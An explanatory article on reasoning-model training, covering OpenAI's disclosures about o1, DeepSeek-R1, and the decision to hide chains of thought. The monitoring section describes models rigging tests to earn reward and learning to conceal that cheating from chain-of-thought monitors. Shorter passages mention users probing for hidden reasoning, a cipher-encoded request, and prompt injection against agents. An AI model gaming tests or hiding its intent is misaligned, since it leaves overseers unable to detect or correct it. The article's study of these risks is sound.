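# How reasoning models are trained: what OpenAI disclosed about o1 in 2024 and what DeepSeek-R1 and its reproductions made public

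## Reasoning models and the parts of their training

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The chain of thought is ordinary text in which the model tries an approach, works out intermediate results, checks them and sometimes starts again. The American company OpenAI brought such models to wide attention with o1 on 12 September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), credited large-scale reinforcement learning and reported strong results in mathematics, programming and science, but gave no method that others could follow. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, and a paper on how it had trained the model.

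Both models are now outdated. OpenAI has retired o1-preview, the first public version, from its API and lists o1 itself as deprecated. The training recipe has lasted longer. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) credit R1 with making large-scale reinforcement learning central to training. The 2026 recipes they survey are more elaborate, and many merge several specialist models into one, but they still build on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

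### From predicting text to answering questions

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks a likely token, appends it and runs the model again. The result continues the text it was given, but may or may not answer a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this with the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied the right name but, because nothing in its training had taught it to stop there, ran on about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties.

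Supervised fine-tuning teaches by example. Developers collect questions with good responses and adjust the model's parameters until those responses become more probable. For a reasoning model, each response contains a long chain of thought. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, write the quantity that training minimises as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,c)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid q)\right]$$

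Here *q* is a question, *c* is the example chain of thought with its answer, and π(*c* | *q*) is the probability that the model with parameters θ assigns to that whole response. If another model writes the examples, the procedure is called distillation.

Reinforcement learning needs no example responses. The model writes its own attempts, a reward function scores them, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Lambert summarizes the procedure as a repeated cycle of sampling several answers to several questions and adjusting the parameters towards the correct answers. Ordinary fine-tuning passes over its data once or twice, whereas this cycle may revisit the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times.

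None of this was new to language models in 2024. Chatbots already got much of their tone from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and a model trained on those comparisons scores the chatbot's responses. For arithmetic problems and computer programs, though, a fixed check can replace that model.

### Why a chain of thought helps

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token because it has a fixed number of layers. Some questions need more successive steps than those layers allow. If the model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes input to the next pass through the layers, and the computation can continue from there.

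Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a formal version of this for transformers, the network design behind most language models. With fixed depth and fixed numerical precision, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that a fixed number of parallel layers of simple logic gates can solve. If it first writes *T* intermediate tokens, it can compute anything that a circuit of *T* gates can, provided that its internal vectors grow slowly with the length of the input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) reports that a chain growing only with the logarithm of the input length adds little, while one growing in proportion to the input adds real power on sequential problems. These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its parameters,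 and don't establish whether training would find that setting.

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) fine-tuned a model of 1.5 billion parameters on multiplication. Its accuracy was nearly perfect when it wrote out the steps. Without them, it began to make errors when multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. Reducing the steps to numbers and symbols did little harm. The researchers then changed a carry digit in the steps from 2 to 4, and the model's next product moved from 59,451 to 59,471, as the altered carry required.

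The model did not always use what it had written. When it multiplied by 1, it tended to copy the number across and ignore an altered carry. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that on certain problems that split into parallel parts, transformers did better with a row of meaningless dots before the answer, because the extra tokens let them do computation that no text described. A readable chain of thought is evidence of how a model reached its answer, but it may therefore be incomplete or misleading.

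### The parts of a recipe

Lambert uses the example of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. A correct solution lists 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 and adds them to get 77. Seven parts of a training recipe affect whether a model does this reliably.

| Part | What it covers | Where it enters the primes problem |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The text-predicting model at the start | It has met prime numbers in text and sometimes lists them correctly |
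| Problems | The training questions, with answers or tests | This question, stored with the answer 77 |
| Reward | The rule that scores an attempt | 1 for a final answer of 77, otherwise 0 |
| Learning algorithm | The rule that turns scores into parameter changes (GRPO for R1) | Attempts ending in 77 become more probable, attempts ending in 78 less |
| Sequence of stages | The order of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | The model may imitate worked sums before it practises on this one |
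| Compute | The computation that training consumes | How many attempts the model makes, and how long each may run |
| Procedure at answer time | What happens when a user asks | One chain of thought, or several followed by a vote |

The parts depend on one another. If the base model never reaches 77, no attempt earns a reward, so there is nothing to reinforce. The model also learns little from the problem if it always reaches 77, because all its attempts then score alike. This dependence on the base model may partly explain why the method arrived when it did. Lambert cites several indications that reinforcement learning for reasoning became workable only with the leading models of about 2024 onwards.

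The sequence of training stages has also varied a lot. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, then about 100,000 human comparisons to train a reward model, then about 100,000 more prompts for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open recipe the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2024, used about a million fine-tuning examples and a million preference pairs. Its final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable problems, used only about 10,000 prompts.

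### Rewarding the answer or the steps

The reward in the table is an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer. It is also a verifiable reward because a fixed check computes it. For code, the check usually runs the program against tests with known results.

Such checks take little compute, but they don't assess the reasoning. Suppose an attempt leaves out 2 and 13 and includes 15, which is not prime. The sum 3 + 5 + 7 + 11 + 15 + 17 + 19 is also 77, so the attempt gets full marks. A process reward model scores each step separately and could mark the faulty list as wrong, but somebody has to train it first, and it can also make mistakes.

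*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), a paper from OpenAI, compared feedback on each step of a solution with feedback on the final answer alone. Human labellers judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. The team trained a process reward model on those labels and an outcome reward model on final answers. Each reward model then picked the best of many solutions written by a single fixed model derived from GPT-4. The process reward model picked correct solutions to 78.2% of 500 test problems, well above the results for the outcome reward model and for a majority vote. Because the two training sets differed, the team repeated the comparison on a smaller scale with identical solutions, and process feedback again gave better results.

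That is good evidence about choosing among finished solutions, but much weaker evidence about training a reasoning model, because the team deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions. Lightman and colleagues also cite an earlier study, by Uesato and others, in which the two kinds of feedback led to similar final performance on grade-school mathematics. When o1 appeared, the published evidence was compatible with either kind of reward.

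### Compute, and how to count successes

Train-time compute is the computation a developer uses to train a model. Test-time compute is the computation the model uses for each answer, and it grows if the chain of thought gets longer or the model makes more attempts. OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy on AIME, a US high-school mathematics exam, against each kind of compute, and accuracy rose in both plots. Heavy reinforcement learning often leads a model to write longer chains, so more train-time compute can also increase test-time compute.

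Once a model makes several attempts, its score depends on how one counts them. Suppose it tries the primes problem ten times:

- four attempts end in 77, the right answer
- three end in 78, having counted 1 as a prime
- two end in 75, having missed 2
- one ends in 58, having missed 19

The share of correct attempts, pass@1, is 4/10, or 40%. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct is pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it from *n* attempts, of which *c* are correct:

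$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* attempts, drawn at random from the *n*, are all wrong. For five attempts at the primes problem it is 6/252, so pass@5 is about 98%. Evaluators average this figure over all the problems in a benchmark.

Majority voting takes the most frequent final answer. Here it returns 77, although six of the ten attempts are wrong, because no single wrong answer appears as often. If the two largest groups were swapped, so that four attempts gave 78 and three gave 77, the vote would return 78, which is wrong, while pass@5 would still be high, at about 92%.

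The gap matters because reaching the pass@k score in practice requires a way to recognise the correct attempt. Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, solved 28.8% of Chen and colleagues' test problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. A further-trained version reached 77.5% when the tests were used to choose among a hundred samples, but 44.5% when the sample with the highest average probability under the model was chosen. Voting works without a checker as long as the answers can be compared. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* to raise the accuracy of Google's PaLM on grade-school problems from 56.5% to 74.4%, with 40 chains of thought per question.

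A model's score on the same exam can vary widely with the number of answers sampled and the method of choosing among them. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on the AIME with a single sample per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples.

### Four meanings of "open"

Developers and journalists call a model open for different reasons. A developer may describe the method in a paper or release the weights (the model's parameters), the training data, or the training code, and may do any of these without the others.

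OpenAI offered o1 only as a service, with none of the four. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published a technical report on its reasoning model Kimi 1.5, but Lambert lists neither the model's weights nor its data as open. DeepSeek released R1's weights and described its method, but according to Zhang and colleagues it did not release the training data or the configurations of the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning stages. Later projects such as Olmo 3 Think, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, were fully open.

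Open weights let outsiders run a model, test it and train it further, but they do not reveal the data it was trained on. The Light-R1 team, whose reproduction is included in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, found that problems from MATH500, a popular test, had leaked into several public training sets, which inflates the scores of models trained on them. Nobody outside DeepSeek can run the same search on the roughly 800,000 examples the company assembled for fine-tuning, because those examples are not public.

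### Timeline, November 2023 to January 2025

- **November 2023:** Press reports describe an OpenAI research project named Q*.
- **February 2024:** DeepSeek introduces GRPO in a paper on its model DeepSeekMath.
- **July 2024:** Reuters reports that OpenAI is working on reasoning under the code name Strawberry.
- **12 September 2024:** OpenAI announces o1 and releases o1-preview.
- **November 2024:** The Tülu 3 paper coins the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", as Lambert and Timbers note.
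- **5 December 2024:** OpenAI releases the full version of o1.
- **December 2024:** DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V3, whose base model becomes the starting point for R1.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-R1 with open weights and a paper on its training.

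## What OpenAI disclosed about o1's training and what it withheld

OpenAI's announcement of o1 on 12 September 2024 was mostly exam scores, with two short paragraphs on the training method. In them, OpenAI said that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm had taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively, that the process was "highly data-efficient", and that accuracy rose with the compute used for training and for answering. It added that the limits on scaling this approach differ from those on pretraining, the text-prediction stage that produces a base model, but did not say what they were. Over the next two years, its researchers gave more details in talks, papers and an essay.

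### Reinforcement learning on the chain of thought

Models before o1 could already write out their steps when prompted to. Giambattista Parascandolo, one of three researchers who discussed o1 at the OpenAI Forum on 3 October 2024, had tried this with GPT-3 in 2021. He gave it a problem about a shop that sold 29 bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, at 7 kilograms a bag. GPT-3 gave the day's total as 46 kilograms. When prompted to think first, it calculated 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and correctly added them to get 322. But such prompts did not work consistently, and the model could not keep a chain of steps going for long. It also had little good material to imitate because, as Parascandolo put it, people don't really write down their inner monologue. Reinforcement learning avoids that shortage because it doesn't need examples to imitate.

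According to the announcement, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when it got stuck. The team apparently did not train these behaviors separately. In *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Brown recalled long discussions about how to get a model to backtrack. The team then tried letting the model think for longer as a baseline, and backtracking and self-correction appeared. Lightman remembered a model, trained after "a bunch of fixes and changes", that outscored all the systems the team had built specifically for mathematics. He said it wrote in its chain of thought that it had gone wrong and should step back.

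This is first-hand testimony that backtracking emerged during training. But OpenAI did not disclose what the fixes and changes were, or whether the model had first imitated example chains of thought that already contained some backtracking.

The researchers disclosed even less about the reward. The Sequoia interviewers asked whether one method covered problems both with and without easily checked answers. Lightman replied that releasing o1 would show what it was good and bad at. At the Forum, an audience member suggested that o1 was good only at mathematics because its reward model had concentrated on the subject. The speakers denied that o1 was good only at mathematics but did not address the reward model, so the exchange doesn't establish whether one existed.

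OpenAI described o1's training as data-efficient but did not disclose how many problems it used, how many attempts the model made at each, or which other method would have needed more. The closest it came to a follow-up was at a Forum, where Parascandolo was asked whether changes in the training data explained o1's gains. He replied that the same data would not have worked as well without the new algorithm. That sounds like an experimental result, but OpenAI has not published the experiment. The data-efficiency claim is plausible if it refers to the number of problems, since training can reuse each one many times, but training on few problems can still use a lot of compute.

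### The two AIME plots

OpenAI supported its third claim with the two plots of o1's AIME accuracy, one against the compute spent on reinforcement learning and the other against the compute spent on answering. Both show pass@1, and both compute axes are logarithmic, so equal distances along them represent equal multiples of compute. The points lie close to a rising straight line, which on such an axis means

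$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} C$$

where *C* is compute and *b* is the number of percentage points gained each time compute grows tenfold.

OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), calculated that each axis covers almost exactly a hundredfold range, and a later version of the figure with relative numbers confirmed this. Over that range, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80% in the test-time plot, but only from about 33% to 66% in the training plot. The slope *b* is about 30 points per tenfold increase in test-time compute and 16 or 17 per tenfold increase in training compute. Raising accuracy by ten percentage points therefore took about twice as much computation per answer, or about four times as much reinforcement learning.

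Relative numbers still don't show what o1 cost to train, how its reinforcement learning compared in size with its pretraining, or how much computation a typical answer took. They also make the test-time plot hard to judge. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) compares it with experiments that ran ordinary language models hundreds or thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. Those brute-force results also looked nearly straight on a logarithmic axis for scores between about 20% and 80%, so a straight line alone is no evidence that o1 used its compute cleverly. The comparison does favour o1 in one respect, because its plot counts a single answer per problem, while the brute-force scores depend on picking out the best of many.

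OpenAI also did not say whether it held the length of the chain of thought fixed while it varied the amount of training, so some of the rise in the training plot may have come from extra test-time compute.

In April 2025 OpenAI showed a longer training curve at the launch of o3, o1's successor. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes from it that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI infers that it covered only reinforcement learning, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% on AIME with one ten-thousandth of the final o3's compute. If that figure had included pretraining, the model would probably have done very badly on AIME. The absolute amount of training compute for o1 remains unknown.

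One Forum speaker mentioned a limit that pretraining does not have. To train a model to think for a year, developers would have to wait a year while it made its attempts.

### The AIME scores and their conditions

The announcement set o1's 74% on the 2024 AIME exams against 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading conventional model at the time. An appendix gives the scores in more detail:

| Model | One answer per problem | Majority vote among 64 answers |
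|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

The 12% for GPT-4o matches neither column. OpenAI did not explain the difference, but it hardly affects the comparison with o1. The middle row matters more because it covers o1-preview, the model customers could use that day. The 74% came from a version that OpenAI had not yet released and had tested, unless otherwise specified, at its maximum test-time compute setting.

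OpenAI also wrote that o1 would rank among the top 500 students in the United States, based on its score of 13.9 out of 15 when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers per problem. With one answer per problem, o1 averaged 11.1. The scoring function shows that OpenAI had a trained model for judging o1's answers. OpenAI did not disclose whether that model, or one like it, also supplied rewards during training.

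o1 improved on o1-preview far more in mathematics than in science. With a single answer per question, it scored 30 points higher on the AIME mathematics exam but only four points higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics (77.3%, up from 73.3%). With a vote among 64 answers, both models scored about 78% on GPQA Diamond.

### The programming olympiad

OpenAI built a specialised system, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Its paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning from o1, focused on hard programming problems and trained the model to write and run C++ programs. The system competed under the same rules as the contestants, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions for each.

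The paper contains much more detail about how o1-ioi chose its submissions than about how OpenAI trained it:

1. The team split each problem into its subtasks, which earn separate marks, and sampled 10,000 programs per subtask. (Elsewhere the paper gives the number as 10,000 per problem.)
2. The model wrote programs that generated random test inputs, and others that checked whether an input obeyed the rules of the subtask. The team accepted an input if at least 75% of the checkers passed it, and used 256 inputs per subtask.
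3. Programs that gave identical outputs on every input went into the same cluster.
4. Each program received a score based on a learned scoring function, its errors on the generated inputs and its failures on the contest's public tests. A cluster's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for every submission already made from it.
5. The system submitted the best program from the best cluster, starting with the hardest subtask, and moved round the subtasks in turn.

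Clustering extends majority voting to programs. Two correct programs may share hardly a line of text, but they should produce the same outputs.

With this procedure, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. Fifty submissions picked at random would have averaged 156. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection procedure, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. No contestant gets 10,000 submissions, so this score is closer to pass@k than to a contest result, but it shows that the samples contained many good programs that the selection procedure had not picked. Selection gained 57 of the 206 points between the random-choice average and the 10,000-submission score.

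OpenAI also measured the effects of training and selection separately, in simulated contests from the website Codeforces, which rates programmers on a scale similar to chess ratings. o1 had a rating of 1,673. The extra training on programming raised it to 1,807. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised it further to 2,092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2,214. Selection therefore added about three times as many points as the extra training.

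A version of o3 soon scored 395.64 on the same olympiad problems without the hand-built procedure, within the limit of 50 submissions. The team sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most test-time compute. In its chain of thought, o3 often wrote a slow but simple program and compared its outputs with those of a faster one, although nobody had designed this check for it. This suggests that more reinforcement learning could replace much of the test-time procedure that OpenAI had built around o1.

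The same paper disclosed that OpenAI had trained o1 to use external tools, especially to write code and run it in a secure environment. OpenAI had left this out of its announcement, and it had not trained o1-preview to run code. When a Forum participant asked in October 2024 about tools for checking intermediate work, the researcher Ahmed El-Kishky answered only that tool use was "on the horizon". Some of o1's advantage over o1-preview in programming may therefore come from practice running code, not just from more of the same training.

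### Safety policies in the chain of thought

Two passages in the announcement seemed contradictory to some readers. In the safety section, OpenAI recommended "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought" as a way to teach a model human values. Later, it said it might want to monitor the hidden chain of thought for signs of manipulation, and so could not "train any policy compliance or user preferences" onto it.

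Most of the explanation came on 20 December 2024, with OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024). It describes the safety training of the o-series, the family of reasoning models that began with o1:

1. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It then gave a reasoning model a set of requests together with the text of the relevant safety policies. The model's chains of thought referred to those policies. A reward model with access to the policies filtered the results.
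3. OpenAI removed the policies from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining examples. The model thus learned to recall the policies without seeing them.
4. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, with the same reward model scoring the attempts.

In one published example, a user encoded a request for untraceable payment methods in a simple letter-substitution cipher. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message, considered what the policy required and concluded that it must refuse.

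In the third step the model learns to imitate whole responses, including the chain of thought. OpenAI acknowledged this and called the method a combination of "process- and outcome-based supervision". In the last step, reinforcement learning, the reward model does not see the chain of thought, according to Halstead and Westover, who studied deceptive answers from o3-mini. A chain that considers breaking a rule can therefore receive the same reward as one that does not, if both lead to the same answer.

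The two passages are consistent if the second was only about reinforcement learning. But its wording was broader, and fine-tuning on chains that cite policies trains policy compliance onto the chain of thought. The conflict is strongest for o1-preview, the model released with the announcement. Halstead and Westover report that OpenAI skipped the reinforcement-learning step of deliberative alignment for that model. If so, o1-preview learned the policies through the fine-tuning step, which acts on the chain of thought.

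### First results in mid-2023

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that a research project called RLSlow produced the first results that made the company confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. Those results came in mid-2023, some months before the press reports about Q* and more than a year before the release of o1-preview. Pachocki did not explain how RLSlow was related to Q* or Strawberry, and he gave no details of the model or its scores.

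Pachocki recalls spending that night at the office with a colleague, trying to take in what the results implied. The Forum speakers instead remembered the work on o1 as gradual improvement, with no single day when it suddenly worked. Both accounts can be true, since a striking early result may still need a year of steady work to become a product.

The essay also includes OpenAI's plainest statement about rewards. Pachocki describes an approach that optimises the outcomes of reasoning but does not supervise the reasoning itself, so a model has no direct incentive to hide objectionable thoughts. He writes that OpenAI has "strived to maintain" this approach since o1-preview. This is evidence that o1 learned from an outcome reward and not from a process reward model like the one Lightman and colleagues had trained, but it is not conclusive. Pachocki was writing two years later and in general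 terms, and the fine-tuning step in deliberative alignment shows that there were exceptions. An outcome reward also does not have to be verifiable. OpenAI could have scored final answers with fixed checks, a trained model or both.

### What remained undisclosed

OpenAI disclosed very little about o1's base model and did not give its name or size in any of these publications. Hongyu Ren told the Forum that for o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model released alongside o1-preview, the company had given reasoning data more weight in pretraining and then applied the same high-compute reinforcement learning. In the system card (safety report) for o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) listed publicly available data and custom datasets developed in-house as pretraining sources. Both statements concern smaller relatives of o1, but Ren's shows that preparation for reasoning could begin well before reinforcement learning,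 so comparing only the training algorithms might miss part of the training process.

Outsiders could observe more of what happened when the models answered a question. On launch day, Willison (2024) went through the developer documentation in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. o1-preview could produce up to 32,768 tokens per request and o1-mini up to 65,536, compared with 16,384 for GPT-4o. OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 tokens for reasoning. Customers paid for the reasoning tokens but, apart from a few examples in the announcement, saw at most a summary of them.

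The table uses the seven parts of a training recipe introduced earlier and includes what OpenAI added after the launch.

| Part | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Extra weight on reasoning data in pretraining, for o1-mini | o1's base model, its size and its pretraining data |
| Problems | An emphasis on science and mathematics, at least for o1-mini; hard programming problems for o1-ioi | How many problems, from where, how difficult, and who supplied the answers |
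| Reward | Optimisation of outcomes without supervision of the reasoning, as a general rule (Pachocki); a reward model with access to the policies, for safety | How OpenAI judged correctness, and whether a trained model took part |
| Learning algorithm | Large-scale reinforcement learning | The algorithm's name, its update rule and its settings |
| Sequence of stages | The order of the safety training; further reinforcement learning from o1 to make o1-ioi | Whether o1 imitated example chains before its first reinforcement learning |
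| Compute | Relative gains over a hundredfold range; ten times as much for o3 as for o1 | Every absolute amount |
| Procedure at answer time | A long chain of thought whose length the model sets; the full selection procedure for o1-ioi | How OpenAI varied test-time compute for its plot, and how it trained the scoring functions |

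## Why OpenAI hid the chain of thought, and who shows it now

ChatGPT users who asked o1-preview a question saw a short, model-written summary of the reasoning and then the answer. Programmers using the API got only the answer and a count of the reasoning tokens. At the output price of $60 per million, the 25,000 tokens that OpenAI suggested allowing for reasoning would cost $1.50 per request.

OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that hiding the traces had disadvantages, and said it had tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the chain of thought in its answer. This helps readers follow the argument for an answer, but it helps much less when the answer is wrong, because the best clue to the error may be an early guess or abandoned attempt that the model wasn't trained to repeat.

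Some users tried to get the model to reveal the rest. Within days of the launch, Landymore reported in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* that OpenAI was emailing such users to warn them to stop. The company wrote that further violations might lead to "loss of access to GPT-4o with Reasoning". One recipient was Marco Figueroa, who managed a Mozilla programme that pays people for finding flaws in AI systems. He complained that the warning got in the way of safety testing.

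### The reasons OpenAI gave in 2024

In the announcement, OpenAI listed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought as reasons for hiding it, without ranking them. It also wrote that it did not want to show users an "unaligned" chain of thought directly, meaning one that might contain things OpenAI would not let the model say in an answer.

OpenAI never explained how user experience justified hiding the chain of thought. Raw traces are long and repetitive, so a summary may well be more pleasant to read. That would justify offering a summary, but it doesn't explain why users couldn't request the full text.

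The competitive reason is easier to infer. OpenAI's reinforcement learning had produced large amounts of the long written reasoning that Parascandolo had found scarce. A competitor with access to o1's traces could have fine-tuned its own model on them and acquired some of o1's ability without working out how OpenAI had trained it.

Monitoring was the only reason OpenAI explained at any length, and it is also the least obvious of the three.

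### The monitoring argument

The argument starts from what reinforcement learning rewards. Suppose a model has to fix a faulty program, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the program then passes its tests. The model can also cheat by rigging the tests. The example below shows four attempts, each scored under two reward rules.

| Attempt | Reward for the outcome only | Outcome reward, cancelled if the reasoning looks bad |
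|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program | 1 | 1 |
| Writes that it will rig the tests, then does so | 1 | 0 |
| Rigs the tests without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |
| Fails the tests | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Training favours attempts that score above the average. With the outcome reward, open and hidden cheating both score 0.25 above the average, so the model learns to cheat, but hiding the cheating earns no extra reward. A person or another model reading the traces can find the open cheating, and the developer can then fix the tests.

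The other rule, which seems stricter, does discourage the attempt that announces the cheating. But the silent cheat now scores 0.5 above the average, the same as the honest repair, so the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it. If training favours silence, the model will still cheat, but the developer will no longer see the evidence in its chain of thought.

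In March 2025 a team at OpenAI tested both parts of this. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one language model to monitor another as it worked on programming tasks. The monitor caught far more cheating when it read the chains of thought than when it saw only actions and outputs. A weaker model could monitor a stronger one, as GPT-4o did with o3-mini. The team then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. Light training reduced cheating, but after heavier training the model still cheated at a significant rate and no longer revealed its intentions in the chain. Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers not to apply strong training pressure to the chain of thought, even if avoiding it makes their models somewhat worse.

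The case for hiding traces also depends on a prediction about companies, since a user who reads a trace does not change the model. If customers see traces, some will complain about rude, alarming or embarrassing passages. The developer then has a commercial reason to clean the traces up, and the easiest way to do so is to train on their content. Showing customers a separate summary removes that reason, because the developer can make the summary as polite as it likes and leave the trace alone.

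That prediction is plausible, but OpenAI didn't need to hide the traces to get the result it wanted. A developer could publish raw traces and refuse to train on complaints about them. Hiding them also doesn't guarantee that result, because a developer could still train on them without outsiders knowing. OpenAI did this to a limited degree in deliberative alignment, when it fine-tuned models on chains of thought that cited its safety policies.

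Pachocki acknowledges another limit to the argument. A model with no incentive to conceal its intentions still has no particular incentive to write them down. If it can misbehave without the chain of thought, the chain may contain no sign of the misbehavior.

### Pachocki's account two years later

Pachocki wrote in his 2026 essay that OpenAI designed o1-preview to hide the chain of thought in order to protect it from "supervision pressure in the long term". He added in a footnote that preventing distillation was a secondary reason, and that keeping the chain suitable for monitoring had been the bigger priority throughout.

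Pachocki's reasons largely overlap with those OpenAI gave in 2024. Both accounts describe supervision pressure, and distillation is a specific way of losing the competitive advantage that OpenAI mentioned then. Pachocki does not give user experience as a reason. The tone has also changed: the 2024 announcement described monitoring as something OpenAI "may wish" to do in future, while Pachocki writes that the company understood its potential significance when it developed the first reasoning models.

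The announcement gives the ranking some support. OpenAI opened its explanation with monitoring and spent most of the passage on it when few customers were asking for monitoring, so Pachocki can't have invented the reason afterwards. What OpenAI did and said about its products fits the ranking less well. In September 2024 it sent emails to protect the secrecy of the traces, even though a handful of curious users could hardly have put much pressure on its training. On 31 January 2025 Kevin Weil, then the company's chief product officer, told users on Reddit that OpenAI would soon show more of the reasoning. He named "competitive distillation" as the obstacle to showing all of it and did not mention monitoring.

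Researchers and product managers at OpenAI may have supported the decision for different reasons. Pachocki was in a position to know what the researchers wanted, but he was writing after two years in which safety had become the more respectable reason to give. Because of this, and because OpenAI would have acted in nearly the same way for either reason, the public record can confirm that monitoring mattered from the beginning but not that it mattered most.

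OpenAI's August 2025 release of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight reasoning models, is a more informative case. Anyone who ran the models could read their full chains of thought. OpenAI said it had not directly supervised those chains, and it advised developers not to show the raw text to their own users. Evidently the company believed it could let outsiders read a chain of thought without directly supervising it in training. Distillation was less of a concern because OpenAI was giving away the models themselves.

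### Paying for text one cannot read

Developers objected from the first day. Willison wrote in his launch notes that he was unhappy with the policy because people who build software on language models need to see how a model handled their prompt. He considered hiding key details a step backwards.

By 2026 the complaints had become more specific, because models now ran for long periods and operated other software. In a June 2026 Hacker News discussion started by 0o_MrPatrick_o0, the user irthomasthomas refused to use or recommend any model with hidden reasoning. The commenter argued that an attacker might slip instructions into the material a model reads, and that the summary might then conceal what the model was doing as a result. The risk is greater with models that call other programs while reasoning, because they could send data out before the customer sees anything. Customers are charged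 for reasoning tokens and can see how many were used, but the same commenter pointed out that they cannot tell whether the model is making progress or going round in circles.

The software developer O'Shei (2026) argues in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that a chain of thought, though not always reliable, is often the first sign that an agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own, is going wrong. He adds that a customer who can read it may be able to stop the agent before it does damage.

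This applies OpenAI's own monitoring argument to its customers. If reading the chain catches misconduct that actions and outputs don't reveal, a business running an agent on its own files has as much use for the chain as OpenAI does. OpenAI can answer that it monitors for everyone, but it can't know what each customer considers a mistake, and customers can't check how closely it looks.

### From full traces to summaries, 2024 to 2025

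Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek showed users the model's full chain of thought in its chat service, first with the R1-Lite preview in November 2024 and then with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. R1's API also returned the chain along with the answer. Because the weights were open, anyone with enough hardware could generate as many traces as they liked, and DeepSeek's licence explicitly allowed them to train other models on the results.

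After R1's release, a company that wanted examples of long reasoning no longer had to extract them from o1, because it could legally generate them with R1 for the cost of running the model. OpenAI still had a competitive reason to hide the reasoning of models better than R1. But for reasoning at about o1's level, hiding it had lost most of its competitive value within five months of o1-preview's release.

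OpenAI moved slightly towards DeepSeek's openness. On 6 February 2025, a week after releasing o3-mini, it began to show ChatGPT users a much fuller account of that model's reasoning. Users still did not see the raw chain of thought. A further processing step reviewed it, removed unsafe content, simplified complicated ideas and, where needed, translated the result into the user's language. The resulting text was more informative than the summaries for o1, but also easier to mistake for the raw chain of thought.

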